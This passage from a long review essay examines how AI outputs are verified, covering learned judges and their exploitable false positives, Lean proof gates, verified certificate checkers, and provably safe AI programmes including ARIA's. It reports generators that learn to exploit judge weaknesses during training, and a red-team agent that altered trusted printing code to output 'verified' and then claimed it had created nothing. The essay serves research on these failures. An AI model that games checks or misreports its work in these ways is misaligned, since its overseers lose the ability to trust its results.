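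When the researchers repeated their search on the hardened judges, they found new phrases with false positive rates between 8.75% and 31%. The experiment used only one pairing of generator and judge. Another project reduced the success of known phrases to 0.1% but never tested the judge in training. Both approaches help against a generator that hits a known weakness by chance, but they give little protection against one that searches as hard as the researchers did.

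If a perfect checker exists, using it occasionally can help. In the arithmetic experiments, using the true checker once every 10 steps turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the generator usually kept producing the trigger and learned to put it next to a correct answer. If the developer later relied on the flawed checker alone, nothing would stop the answers from getting worse again.

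Another option is to correct the training formula for the verifier's known error rates. This works to some extent for random errors, but it failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong labels, even with the true rates supplied. Nobody has tried it on exploitable false positives. The survey found no method shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

### The case for imperfect verifiers

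Much of the evidence suggests that an imperfect learned verifier may be good enough. Random errors often only slow learning, and the generator trained with the 30-billion-parameter judge did nearly as well as the one trained with real tests. In another study, judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved a generator, while those that were right 81% of the time or less made it worse than when it started. DeepSeek and NVIDIA reached gold-medal scores in mathematics with imperfect verifiers.

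The alternatives to learned verifiers also make errors. Simple programs that compare a final answer with the correct one often fail to recognize the same answer in a different form. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Four widely used configurations of such programs accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of correct answers, rewritten in equivalent forms. Unit tests can accept wrong solutions. An attacker could get a known wrong solution past the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. A kernel will also accept a correct proof of a badly written formal statement.

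Some of these errors are more dangerous than others. A program that rejects 1/2 because the answer key has 0.5 mostly teaches the generator to write decimals. Weak unit tests are worse, because a generator can learn to pass them without solving the problem, but a person can read the tests and add missing cases. A person can also correct a mistaken formal statement before training begins. A neural network's false positives come from millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read this way, so the only way to find them is to search for wrong outputs that the network accepts.

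The pessimists' evidence also has gaps. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model, and the generators rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. The worst collapses happened with planted flaws or fairly weak judges. The large AI companies train much bigger models with better judges, so they may have fewer such failures, but a stronger generator is also better at finding the remaining weaknesses. The defenders are right that a verifier doesn't need to be perfect, but they haven't shown that a low error rate before training is enough to make it safe.

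### What to report before trusting a verifier

A developer who wants others to rely on a learned verifier should first publish its false positive and false negative rates separately. A single accuracy figure can hide the fact that a verifier accepts most wrong outputs, as Claude Opus 4.8 did with proofs. The developer should also report the rates' margins of error and the exact model, prompt and threshold, since changing the prompt alone tripled precision in Mahdavi and colleagues' test. If the verifier is used as a filter, the developer also has to estimate what share of outputs will be correct in actual use, because without that estimate nobody can work out how likely an accepted output is to be correct.

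The test outputs should come from the generator that the verifier will judge. If the verifier supplies rewards, *Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring its errors on the generator's outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted measure of quality alongside the verifier's scores throughout. A growing gap between the two is the clearest sign of overoptimization. The developer should also repeat the training several times, since a judge that caused collapse in 5 of 10 runs could easily look safe in a single run.

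If the system combines several checks, the developer should measure how often they all fail together rather than calculate it from their separate error rates. After any hardening, someone should search for new attacks from scratch and report how often they succeed. It would also help to publish how often the human labels are wrong and how well a crude rule, such as the one about triangles, does on the same test.

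Measuring a learned verifier's errors requires some outputs whose correctness people can establish. People often can't do this for the hardest outputs, so the developer has to use error rates from easier problems or weaker generators. The report should then name those problems and generators, because verifiers accept fewer correct solutions on hard problems and miss more of a strong generator's mistakes.

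## Using both kinds of checker on the same output

A kernel can sometimes check an output that people can't judge themselves, even if the output is in ordinary language. Another AI usually has to translate the claim into a formal language first, and the kernel's guarantee does not cover the translation. The strength of a combined system's guarantee therefore depends on which steps of the check rely on a neural network.

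### A proof gate for informal answers

In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on mathematics problems without using the answer key. For each problem, the generator writes eight solutions, and the most common final answer becomes the candidate. One model translates the problem and the candidate answer into up to eight Lean statements. A second model picks a statement that it judges faithful, and a third makes up to 16 attempts to prove it. If Lean accepts a proof, every solution with that answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

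One problem is to find the maximum of xy(72 − 3x − 4y) for positive x and y with 3x + 4y < 72. The candidate answer was 1152. The prover proved a Lean statement that 1152 is the least upper bound of the values the expression can take. A language model judging the same answer went wrong after assuming, without justification, that x and y were equal.

The answers that passed the gate were correct 84.5% of the time, compared with 75.9% for those the language model accepted. The gate was stricter and accepted 88.0% of the correct answers, while the language model accepted 96.1%.

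A bad translation can lead to a false acceptance. Suppose the translator had left out the condition that x and y are positive. Both could then be large negative numbers, and the expression would have no upper limit. Lean's library defines the least upper bound of an unbounded set of real numbers as 0, so the prover could give a valid proof that the answer is 0. If 0 were the most common answer, the solutions that gave it would earn the full reward.

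The model that compares the statements is supposed to catch this, but about 12% of the translations it approved in one test were unfaithful, as were 18% and 20% on two outside test sets. When a translation doesn't compile, a correct answer may go unrewarded, but a wrong answer is never rewarded. Chen and colleagues describe translation failures as conservative errors in this sense, but a translation that compiles and means something else can lead to a wrong answer being rewarded. Giving the prover 16 attempts instead of one raised the share of correct answers it accepted from about 30% to nearly 90%, while precision stayed near 85%. This fits their view that the false acceptances come from the translation and not from the proof search.

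Training with the gate still worked about as well as training on the true answers. One model's average score on nine benchmarks rose from 23.95 to 35.40 with the gate, compared with 35.56 with the true answers. Of the other two models, one did slightly better with the gate and one did equally well with either. The generator can influence the gate only through its final answer, which may leave it little room to learn to exploit the gate's errors. But the largest model had only 7 billion parameters, and the gate could work less well with a stronger generator or a longer run.

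When the system finds no proof, it still assigns rewards, although nothing has verified the answers. It slightly penalizes the majority answer and favours the more popular of the remaining answers. In the paper's example, four solutions share the majority answer and get −0.025 each, three share another answer and get 0.108 each, and one stands alone and gets −0.225. For one of the models, this fallback applied to 47% of cases at the start of training and 29% near the end.

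The fallback improves training, since giving no reward in these cases lowered the first model's average to 33.48. Rewarding the unproved majority lowered it to 28.26, worse than majority voting without Lean. But the kernel doesn't check the fallback's rewards, so its guarantee covers only some of the training.

### Splitting an argument into steps

Checking only the final answer leaves the reasoning behind it unchecked. To check the reasoning, a system can divide an argument into steps, send those that can be formalized to a prover, and send the rest to a learned verifier.

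Suppose a report argues that a solar farm will repay its cost within nine years. A prover can check the repayment schedule, but a learned verifier has to judge the forecast of electricity prices. The proof guarantees only that the farm will repay its cost in time if prices follow the forecast. The system should also test whether the informal steps contradict one another, because a prover could derive any conclusion from contradictory assumptions.

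The share of steps that a prover covers can be a misleading measure of its benefit. Suppose a learned verifier misses 20% of wrong steps, and a prover then checks 80% of the steps instead and misses no errors in them. If errors are spread evenly across the steps, the number of undetected errors falls by 80%. But if three-quarters of the errors are in the informal steps, which the prover can't check, it falls by only 25%. The informal steps may well contain more than their share of the errors, since people and models can check routine algebra more easily than a forecast.

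Lean already gives feedback on single steps when the whole proof is formal. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses this feedback in training. Lean reports which tactic failed, so the reward can depend on where a proof went wrong as well as whether it compiled. The method needs no learned verifier, but it works only for arguments already written in Lean.

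The rule for combining verdicts matters as much as the division of work. If a system requires every step to pass, a learned verifier can't override a failed proof. If either checker's approval is enough, the system accepts every wrong output that the learned verifier approves. Some mathematics training applies the second rule to whole answers. A simple program compares each answer with the key, and a language model rechecks the ones it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* describes one such system, which improved scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. Another improved scores by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. These gains come from accepting correct answers that the program rejected because of their format. *Checking the Checkers* does not report how often its language model accepted wrong answers.

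*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) gives a fuller example of dividing the work, though with people in place of the learned verifier. Tan split the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing into 17 units and chose a form of checking for each. An AI-written program that generated the part's geometry passed all 23 automatic checks. Established engineering software then calculated the stresses, which were low enough to meet the criteria. But the calculation did not pass a preset test of whether a finer model would give the same result, so an engineer had to judge the affected criteria. A system that checked only the final stresses would have passed them. Tan sensibly does not claim that the workflow as a whole was safe, since the checks covered the geometry and not every requirement for the part.

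### Verified checkers for untrusted solvers

A neural network can also write the checker, provided that someone proves the checker sound. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, had AI agents write such checkers for solvers that test whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Anyone can check a solution by substituting it into the conditions. But if the solver reports that no solution exists, which might mean that no attack on a system is possible, the user has nothing to inspect unless the solver supplies a certificate.

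Take these four conditions on two true-or-false variables:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

A certificate that conditions 1 to 4 conflict needs two steps. The first shows that x must be true, because if x were false, condition 1 would make y true and condition 2 would fail. The second shows that if x is true, conditions 3 and 4 require y to be both true and false. Each step lists the conditions it uses, so the checker doesn't have to search for them and can be small enough to verify.

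The agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote a specification, a soundness proof and a simple checker in Isabelle. They then wrote a faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus. For conditions like those above, the theorem about the fast checker is

$$\text{accepted} \;\Rightarrow\; \exists f.\ \text{parse}(b)=f \,\wedge\, \neg\,\text{sat}(f),$$

where b is the input file. If the checker accepts, the file contains a formula f that has no solution. The agents built similar checkers for solvers that handle arithmetic and optimization. A person reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs.

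Verus relies on a solver called z3, so a bug in z3 could have undermined the proofs about the Rust checkers. Philipp had the agents modify z3 to produce certificates, and the new checkers accepted all 3,726 of the answers that Verus needed for 20 Rust packages, three of which contained the checkers themselves. The other 17 were examples that he or an agent had written, so the result doesn't predict how well the method would work on other people's code.

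This extra checking took about 22 minutes on a laptop, about as long as Verus took to verify the packages, but for one of the three checkers it took seven times as long. The larger drawback is the amount of new code, about 45,000 lines of Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust, plus parsers and other tools.

The trusted base still includes the Isabelle kernel, the compilers, the part of Verus that reads Rust programs, the parsers and the specifications. In an early version, the proof also didn't cover the code that prints the verdict. Swapping two calls would have made the program print "verified" for every certificate it rejected, and Verus would still have accepted the program. The agents later extended the proof to cover this.

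In a deliberate attack on the system, the verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the tools around them had six gaps. One attacking agent changed the trusted printing code so that a computer setting could make it print "verified" instead of a rejection, then reported that it had created nothing. The agents closed the gaps, but the protective tools still run under the same user account as the agents they restrict.

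Learned judgment helped in reviewing the specifications. One specification, of how Verus turns programs into questions for z3, failed four of its six reviews, although it had passed all of the agents' own tests each time. The reviewers supplied concrete counterexamples, which others could check without trusting the reviewers, but a review that finds no errors leaves others nothing similar to check. All the agents also came from one model family, so they could easily miss the same errors.

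The new checkers also exposed faults in other tools. An existing certificate checker accepted a "proof" that a formula with a solution had none. A new solver called Sundance ignored commands that withdrew earlier conditions, so it could produce a valid proof about the wrong problem. This fault resembles an unfaithful translation, and a sound checker catches it only if it reads the original problem directly.

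### Models that have to convince a sound verifier

The generator can also learn to produce certificates for its own answers. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls a model self-proving if it usually gives a correct answer and gets a fixed, hand-written verifier to accept it.

One example is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53. The model supplies the answer and two other integers, 1 and −1, as a certificate. The verifier checks that 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both numbers.

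These checks are enough because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides 212 − 159, which is 53, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. A model that claimed 51 would fail because 51 doesn't divide 212. A model that claimed 1 would pass the division test, but it could not supply a valid certificate, because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53 and so can't equal 1.

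In general, the verifier V has some soundness error s, which limits how often any prover can get a wrong answer accepted. A model P_θ is β-self-proving if V accepts its answer y often enough on inputs x from a distribution μ:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim P_\theta(x)}[\langle V,P_\theta\rangle(x,y)\ \text{accepts}] \ge \beta.$$

Training affects only β, which is an average. The limit s holds even for a badly trained or adversarial network. A β-self-proving model is correct with probability at least β − s, because the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. In the divisor example s is zero, so every accepted answer is correct.

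The main theorem of Amit and colleagues covers training a model to imitate exchanges that the verifier accepted. Under certain assumptions, the model becomes (1 − ε)-self-proving on average after a number of examples proportional to C²/ε², where C is the maximum length of the prover's messages. A certificate twice as long can therefore need four times as many examples. One assumption, a form of concavity, does not generally hold for neural networks, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training a real model will succeed. If training fails, the only effect is that the model proves fewer of its answers.

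The experiments used a very small network and numbers up to 10,000. When trained only to give answers, the network was right 99.8% of the time. After training on certificates, it was right 98.8% of the time but could prove only 60.3% of its answers. Further training with the verifier's verdicts as rewards raised the proven share to 78.3% and took over a month on one graphics processor. Showing the model intermediate steps of the calculation worked better, raising the share to 96.0%. The verifier accepted no wrong answers from that model but rejected some correct ones, since the model was right 98.6% of the time.

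This is the strongest of the combinations, but each task needs its own verifier and an exact definition of a correct answer.

### Kernels as anchors for learned verifiers

Some researchers propose using formal cases to keep a learned verifier accurate on outputs that nobody can state formally. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) call the kernel a "trust anchor". The learned verifier checks outputs that the kernel can't, and its developers regularly test and retrain it on cases that the kernel can decide.

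Their own experiments used programs, which they checked by execution instead of with a kernel. In the simplest experiment, the task was to find a hidden program of four operations. Programs selected by execution from 2,048 candidates matched 83% of the test cases on average, while those selected by a crude learned verifier matched only 10%. In a later training experiment, a generator lost 90% of its true reward while a fixed verifier's scores kept rising. When the researchers retrained the verifier using true results for 10% of the outputs, the true reward stayed six times as high as with the fixed verifier.

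The anchor's usefulness depends on which cases it covers. Labels for the outputs the generator was currently producing were about ten times as useful as labels for random ones. Similarly, *Checking the Checkers* reports that true labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse in training when researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

Two other results are evidence against relying on a simple programme of regular tests. An alarm that Reddy M and Karmakar designed to detect a deteriorating verifier failed its first test. Adjusting the verifier's scores to be correct on average did not make it more sound, and made some of its worst mistakes more severe. Testers therefore need to look for the most convincing wrong outputs instead of measuring average accuracy.

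These experiments retrained and tested verifiers on programs alone. The anchoring proposal needs more than that, because its purpose is to support trust in a verifier where there is no anchor. A developer can measure the false positive rate on formalizable cases, but needs a bound on the rate for the others:

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{informal}} \le \text{FPR}_{\text{formal}} + \delta$$

The bound is useful only if δ is small and the developer can estimate it, and the kernel provides no way to do so. Unlike most claims, formalizable ones have precise definitions. A business plan can fail because its writer overlooked a competitor, and a verifier could be excellent at checking algebra without ever learning to detect that kind of omission. Accuracy may not carry over even within mathematics. The verifier that Mahdavi and colleagues trained became much more precise on written proofs but hardly improved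 on problems with numerical answers.

Labels from the formal cases are also less clear than the proposal suggests. A Lean proof of a claim doesn't show that the generator's written argument is right, and a failed proof search doesn't show that the claim is false. When a model does the translation, as in the proof gate, some labels will be wrong. With errors in 15% of acceptances, the labels would be too unreliable to show whether a verifier's false positive rate is 1% or 3%.

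Developers could test the assumption by treating a formalizable subject as if it were informal. They might train a verifier on algebra and number theory, then use a kernel to measure its errors in geometry. A much higher error rate in geometry than in the training subjects would be a strong reason not to trust the verifier on economics. A small difference would be encouraging, but they would still need experts to label some economic arguments.

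Anchoring is therefore more useful for identifying bad verifiers than for confirming good ones. A verifier that fails on formal cases is unlikely to be reliable on vaguer ones, and testing for this takes little work once the formal cases exist. Retraining the verifier on those cases can also help when the generator's informal mistakes resemble its formal ones.

### Choosing a check

Tan argues that different forms of checking give different kinds of guarantee, which can't be ranked on one scale. It makes more sense to choose by the type of output:

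| Type of output | Suitable check | What has a guarantee | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation or solver result with a short certificate | A simple or formally verified checker | The result, for the problem as the checker reads it | Whether the specification and parser are right |
| Theorem | A kernel | The formal statement | Whether the statement and its definitions are faithful |
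| Program | Proof against a specification, plus tests | The specified behaviour | Requirements that the specification omits |
| Mathematical answer in ordinary language | Translation, then a proof gate | The translated statement | The translation and the written reasoning |
| Argument with some formal steps | A prover for those steps, a learned verifier for the rest | The formal steps, given their assumptions | The informal steps and the links between them |
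| Forecast, advice or summary | A learned verifier tested on similar outputs, with expert review when the stakes are high | Only separate constraints, such as a budget limit | Nearly everything else |

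## Judging safety programmes built on proofs or on learned verifiers

Checking every output of an AI system doesn't establish that the system is safe, because harm can come from a long series of actions that each look harmless, or from something nobody thought to check. Some researchers therefore want a powerful AI to act only when it can prove that its action meets a safety specification. Others expect learned verifiers to supervise AI systems, eventually including systems whose work people can't judge on their own.

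### The case for provable safety

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, start from the fact that even the most intelligent AI cannot prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. They propose that powerful AI systems should consist entirely of proof-carrying code, the method Necula and Lee used for packet filters, and that computer chips should run nothing else. AI would write the code and the proofs, while people would control the specification and would not let AI write the proof checker.

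The plan also covers physical devices. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA and spread it with drones. In a provably safe world, the design software, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each contain secure hardware that prevents them from operating without a proof of safety. The plan would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the chips that run AI.

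They call this the only guaranteed way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people at any task. Their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states. If a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way.

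This is correct for a fully described computer, since a proof could in principle go through every state the computer can reach. But 300 bits of memory already allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find or check. The argument also applies only to the description of the computer, which a real computer may not match if, for example, it has a faulty wire.

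*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader family of approaches, each with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The verifier here is usually software that works with proofs rather than a neural network that judges outputs. It can prove that failure is impossible or put an upper limit on the probability of failure.

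Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. These are some of the grades:

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Very ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A black-box simulator that learned from data | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| Specification | People's intuitive judgments | Handwritten rules for a few properties | Everything that people might want, in every context |
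| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated attacks that would eventually cover every input | A proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough to read |

They consider testing alone inadequate for dangerous systems, and compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using explicit models more than it supports formal proof, since engineers made bridges safer with approximate models and generous safety margins.

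They also expect political benefits. Outsiders could read and challenge a written specification, and countries that distrust each other could check the same certificate, much as nuclear treaties depend on each side being able to verify what the other does. Once good specifications and tools existed, checking each new AI system would take less work.

### A certificate for a water tank

A small example shows what such a guarantee covers. A water tank overflows if the level exceeds 1,000 millimetres. Once a minute, a controller reads the level. If it is 900 millimetres or less, the controller opens the inlet valve for the next minute, which adds at most 50 millimetres. Otherwise, it keeps the valve shut. People draw as much water as they like.

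In Lean, the world model and the main theorem could be:

```lean
def nextLevel (h d : Nat) : Nat :=
  (if h ≤ 900 then h + 50 else h) - d

theorem stays_low (h d : Nat) (start : h ≤ 950) :
    nextLevel h d ≤ 950 := by
  unfold nextLevel
  split <;> omega
```

Here h is the current level and d is the amount people draw during the minute. Lean's rule that subtraction stops at zero fits this case, because a tank can't hold a negative amount of water. The theorem means that if the level is at most 950 now, it will be at most 950 a minute later. The valve opens only if the level is at most 900, and the level can then rise by at most 50. If the valve stays shut, the level cannot rise. A tank that starts at or below 950 therefore never goes above 950, so it never overflows.

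The proof holds for every d, so nobody has to predict how much water people will use. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same approach for human behaviour in general. The world model allows a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to cover all of them.

Now suppose the valve is worn and lets in 1 millimetre a minute when shut. At night, when nobody draws water, the level can rise from 950 to above 1,000 in 51 minutes, and the tank overflows. The theorem is still true and the kernel was right to accept its proof, but the theorem only covers a tank whose valve doesn't leak.

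The formal method becomes useful again if an engineer thinks of the leak. Changing the `h` after `else` to `h + 1` makes the theorem false, and a prover can give the counterexample h = 950 and d = 0. The controller can't fix this because the valve is already shut, so the engineer has to add a drain or a second valve. Without either, the engineer can still prove that a tank starting at 950 is safe for 50 minutes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using limited guarantees like this one and having the system shut down or move to a safe state unless someone verifies it again in time.

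They also recommend a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. According to the original model, the level can't rise while the valve is shut. If the sensor can register a rise of 10 millimetres, the monitor will detect the leak after 10 minutes, which leaves a backup system 40 minutes to close the supply pipe. But a sensor stuck at 880 would make both the controller and the monitor fail. The valve would stay open, and the constant reading would fit the model, since people might be drawing exactly 50 millimetres a minute.

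We can include doubt about the model in the guarantee. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε in each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the specification holds for n steps with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

For the tank, an error rate ε of one in a million per minute gives a guarantee of only about 59% for a year, because a year has 525,600 minutes. At one in a billion, the guarantee is 99.95%. The proof doesn't determine ε, so someone has to estimate it from experience with valves.

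### Verifying a neural network directly

The tank's controller is a simple rule, but modern AI systems are neural networks. A very small network can do the same job. Its two neurons use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

$$f(h) = \text{ReLU}(901 - h) - \text{ReLU}(900 - h)$$

The valve is fully open when f is 1 and shut when f is 0. A verifier could try to prove that f never exceeds 1 by computing each neuron's range separately. For levels from 0 to 1,000, the first neuron ranges from 0 to 901 and the second from 0 to 900, so the difference is at most 901, which is correct but too loose to prove the claim.

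An exact proof has to account for which neurons are active. Up to 900 mm, both are active and f is 1. Between 900 and 901 mm, only the first is active and f falls from 1 to 0. Above 901 mm, neither is active and f is 0. The network therefore behaves the same as the original rule for whole millimetres, and the tank's certificate applies to it too.

A network with n such neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider. Solvers can rule out most of them, but the growth still limits the method. In 2017 a solver called Reluplex proved properties of 300-neuron networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. One such property was a limit on one of the network's scores when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, mostly to prove the narrower property that small changes to the pixels of one picture won't change its label.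 A proof for one photograph of a stop sign doesn't cover another photograph, or a sign with a sticker on it.

Large language models have billions of parameters and are much further out of reach. In 2024, researchers tried to prove how accurate some toy networks of the same general design were. Even their less demanding proofs needed computation that grew almost with the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width would require nearly eight times as much. Even with unlimited computation, nobody could prove that a model "never helps anyone build a weapon", because nobody has a formula for that requirement.

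Tegmark and Omohundro agree that large networks are too messy to verify, so they want to use networks to discover algorithms and then convert those algorithms into ordinary code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated tool that did this for a network that had learned to add numbers. The tool produced a Python program, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that an AI may already need to be an AGI to turn all its own knowledge into code, and that this could be too late.

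A neural network can also stay in use if another network learns a certificate for it. For a power grid, the certificate might be a function that gives each state of the grid a number, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. If every step from an unstable state lowers the number, the grid will settle. Finding such a function is hard, but checking it is much easier. These certificates are important to a British programme that has been trying since 2024 to put guaranteed safe AI into practice.

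### What the UK programme has funded and changed

The Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, who led the paper on guaranteed safe AI. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 statement of the programme's aims, explains that the original goal was to show that advanced AI could be economically useful behind a "gatekeeper" that would release the AI's outputs only with a mathematical guarantee. Successful demonstrations were supposed to help persuade the world that nobody should deploy powerful AI in any other way.

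The plan had separate strands for building the mathematical tools, training AI to use them and applying them to physical systems such as energy grids. The tools strand included university research on the underlying theory and six teams working on questions of law, ethics and governance. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams across the UK received funding under the applications strand.

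ARIA has since abandoned much of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why he cancelled the next stage of the AI training strand shortly before applications closed. Commercial models had improved faster than he expected, so they would probably gain most of the skills he wanted to pay for anyway. He thought he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

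ARIA later cancelled the second phase of physical applications, but the first-phase projects are continuing to their planned end. It had based that strand on the assumption that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available, which it now considers disproved. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI.

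In late 2026 the main application is cybersecurity. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* announced £20 million for teams working in eight-week sprints, so they could adjust their goals as AI improved. ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight projects, whose targets range from software for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. An earlier American military programme provides a good precedent. Its formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system core, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even in a crewed helicopter.

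The finished work that ARIA features is more modest. A team studying pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test systems. The mathematical toolkit is still in development, and the programme ends in December 2027.

These changes were probably sensible, but they removed the most ambitious part of the safety argument. A verified firewall can protect a water company from an AI-assisted attack, but it doesn't make the attacking AI safe. The programme still depends on other kinds of safety research. Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030, because that affects how much help AI can give with the proofs.

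### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. One of his examples is the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that its landing software would not fail because of certain bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

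The problem is worse for biology. Dickson argues that to predict what a new virus would do to people, we would need to simulate the virus and a human body for years. One of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation would also need accurate starting data. Scientists at Google took years to map one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole brain at the same resolution would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

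One reader objected that Dickson's criticism is a caricature, because Dalrymple and colleagues propose narrower checks, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. That kind of check is feasible, because a machine can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and someone can prove that it refuses every match, although the proof would not cover a pathogen missing from the list. But Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI that would verify whether any given sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit, and Dickson's criticism of that proposal is fair.

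Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection more bluntly in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that such a model would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to write formally verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Even people who are extremely worried about AI share some of these doubts. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page titled *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, which answers "No" because any proof about an AI's behaviour could rest on a mistaken view of how the world works.

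Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, while a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit. Both points are right, but neither shows that the resulting guarantee will be strong enough to be useful, since in the tank example a model that sounded very reliable gave a guarantee of only 59%.

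They also argue that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan to harm humanity would need an accurate model of the world, so if such an AI can exist, an accurate enough model can too. This is less convincing, because a safety proof has to cover every plan, while an attacker only needs to understand the world well enough for one plan to work. The attacker's knowledge could also be in a neural network that nobody can turn into a readable model.

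In the comments on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro replied to Dickson that known physics already describes everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits. Other readers answered that physicists still rely on experiments to connect the basic equations to larger-scale behaviour, and that physicists who had never seen ice could not work out from those equations how water freezes under high pressure. This dispute matters less than it seems to, because the tank's guarantee failed for a reason that known physics covers and engineers already understand, which is that valves leak.

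Dickson also infers from the lack of such proofs today that they aren't practical, since a proof that a drone can't crash would be worth a lot of money. Omohundro answers that proofs used to be too laborious and that AI would soon change this. He cited predictions that AI would match a human PhD at proving theorems by 2026, which turned out to be right. But making proofs easier helps only where the difficulty of proving was the obstacle, and for drones we also lack an accurate model of wind, birds and people.

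Young claims in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are fundamental. One of his results is that even simplified forms of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, which implies that no known method solves every case quickly. This is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because every "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem has a certificate that is quick to check. In the proof-based programme, AI does the slow search for the certificate and a small program checks it.

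### Harm outside the system

Omohundro says his main aim is to protect infrastructure. He wants software without security holes, hardware that doesn't leak secrets, and trusted systems that carry out an untrusted AI's design or action only after checking a proof about it. These goals are much more realistic than proving that an AI will never harm anyone. People can design software, chips and control systems to be easy to verify, as the aircraft and operating-system projects showed, but a proof about harm would have to cover the human body, which they can't redesign.

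A reader of the same essay accepted much of this but found a gap. We can prove that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions. But the program might also send a series of ordinary requests to a database elsewhere on the internet and happen to trigger an unknown bug there. Ruling this out would require a specification of everything that could go wrong in every system the program might contact, so proving that a program won't damage other systems is harder than proving that nobody can break it.

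Another reader suggested that a hostile AGI could avoid protected infrastructure by building its own somewhere hidden. Omohundro called this problem potentially huge. His long-term solution requires all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before that to be the most dangerous. This requirement is as much political as technical. Tegmark would make it illegal to build AGI without quantitative safety limits, but ARIA's experience with gatekeepers suggests that international agreement will be hard to get.

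Harm is also hard to express as a formula. Dickson gives the example of a real photograph presented in a misleading context, which can misinform people although nothing in it is false. Miranda, however, sees no reason in principle why values, relationships or even love could not be described mathematically. That may be true, but a gatekeeper needs a specific description that people have agreed to use. Ammann's programme has funded research on how groups with different attitudes to risk could agree on one.

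Finally, someone has to check that the proof applies to the machine actually in use. Dickson points out that a DNA synthesizer might come with a flawless proof and still have a hidden modification, and that a person using a chatbot over the internet can't tell which model is answering. He concludes that such proofs would need continuous physical inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. Someone would still have to inspect the factory that makes the hardware, but inspectors would have fewer places to visit.

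### The case for learned verifiers

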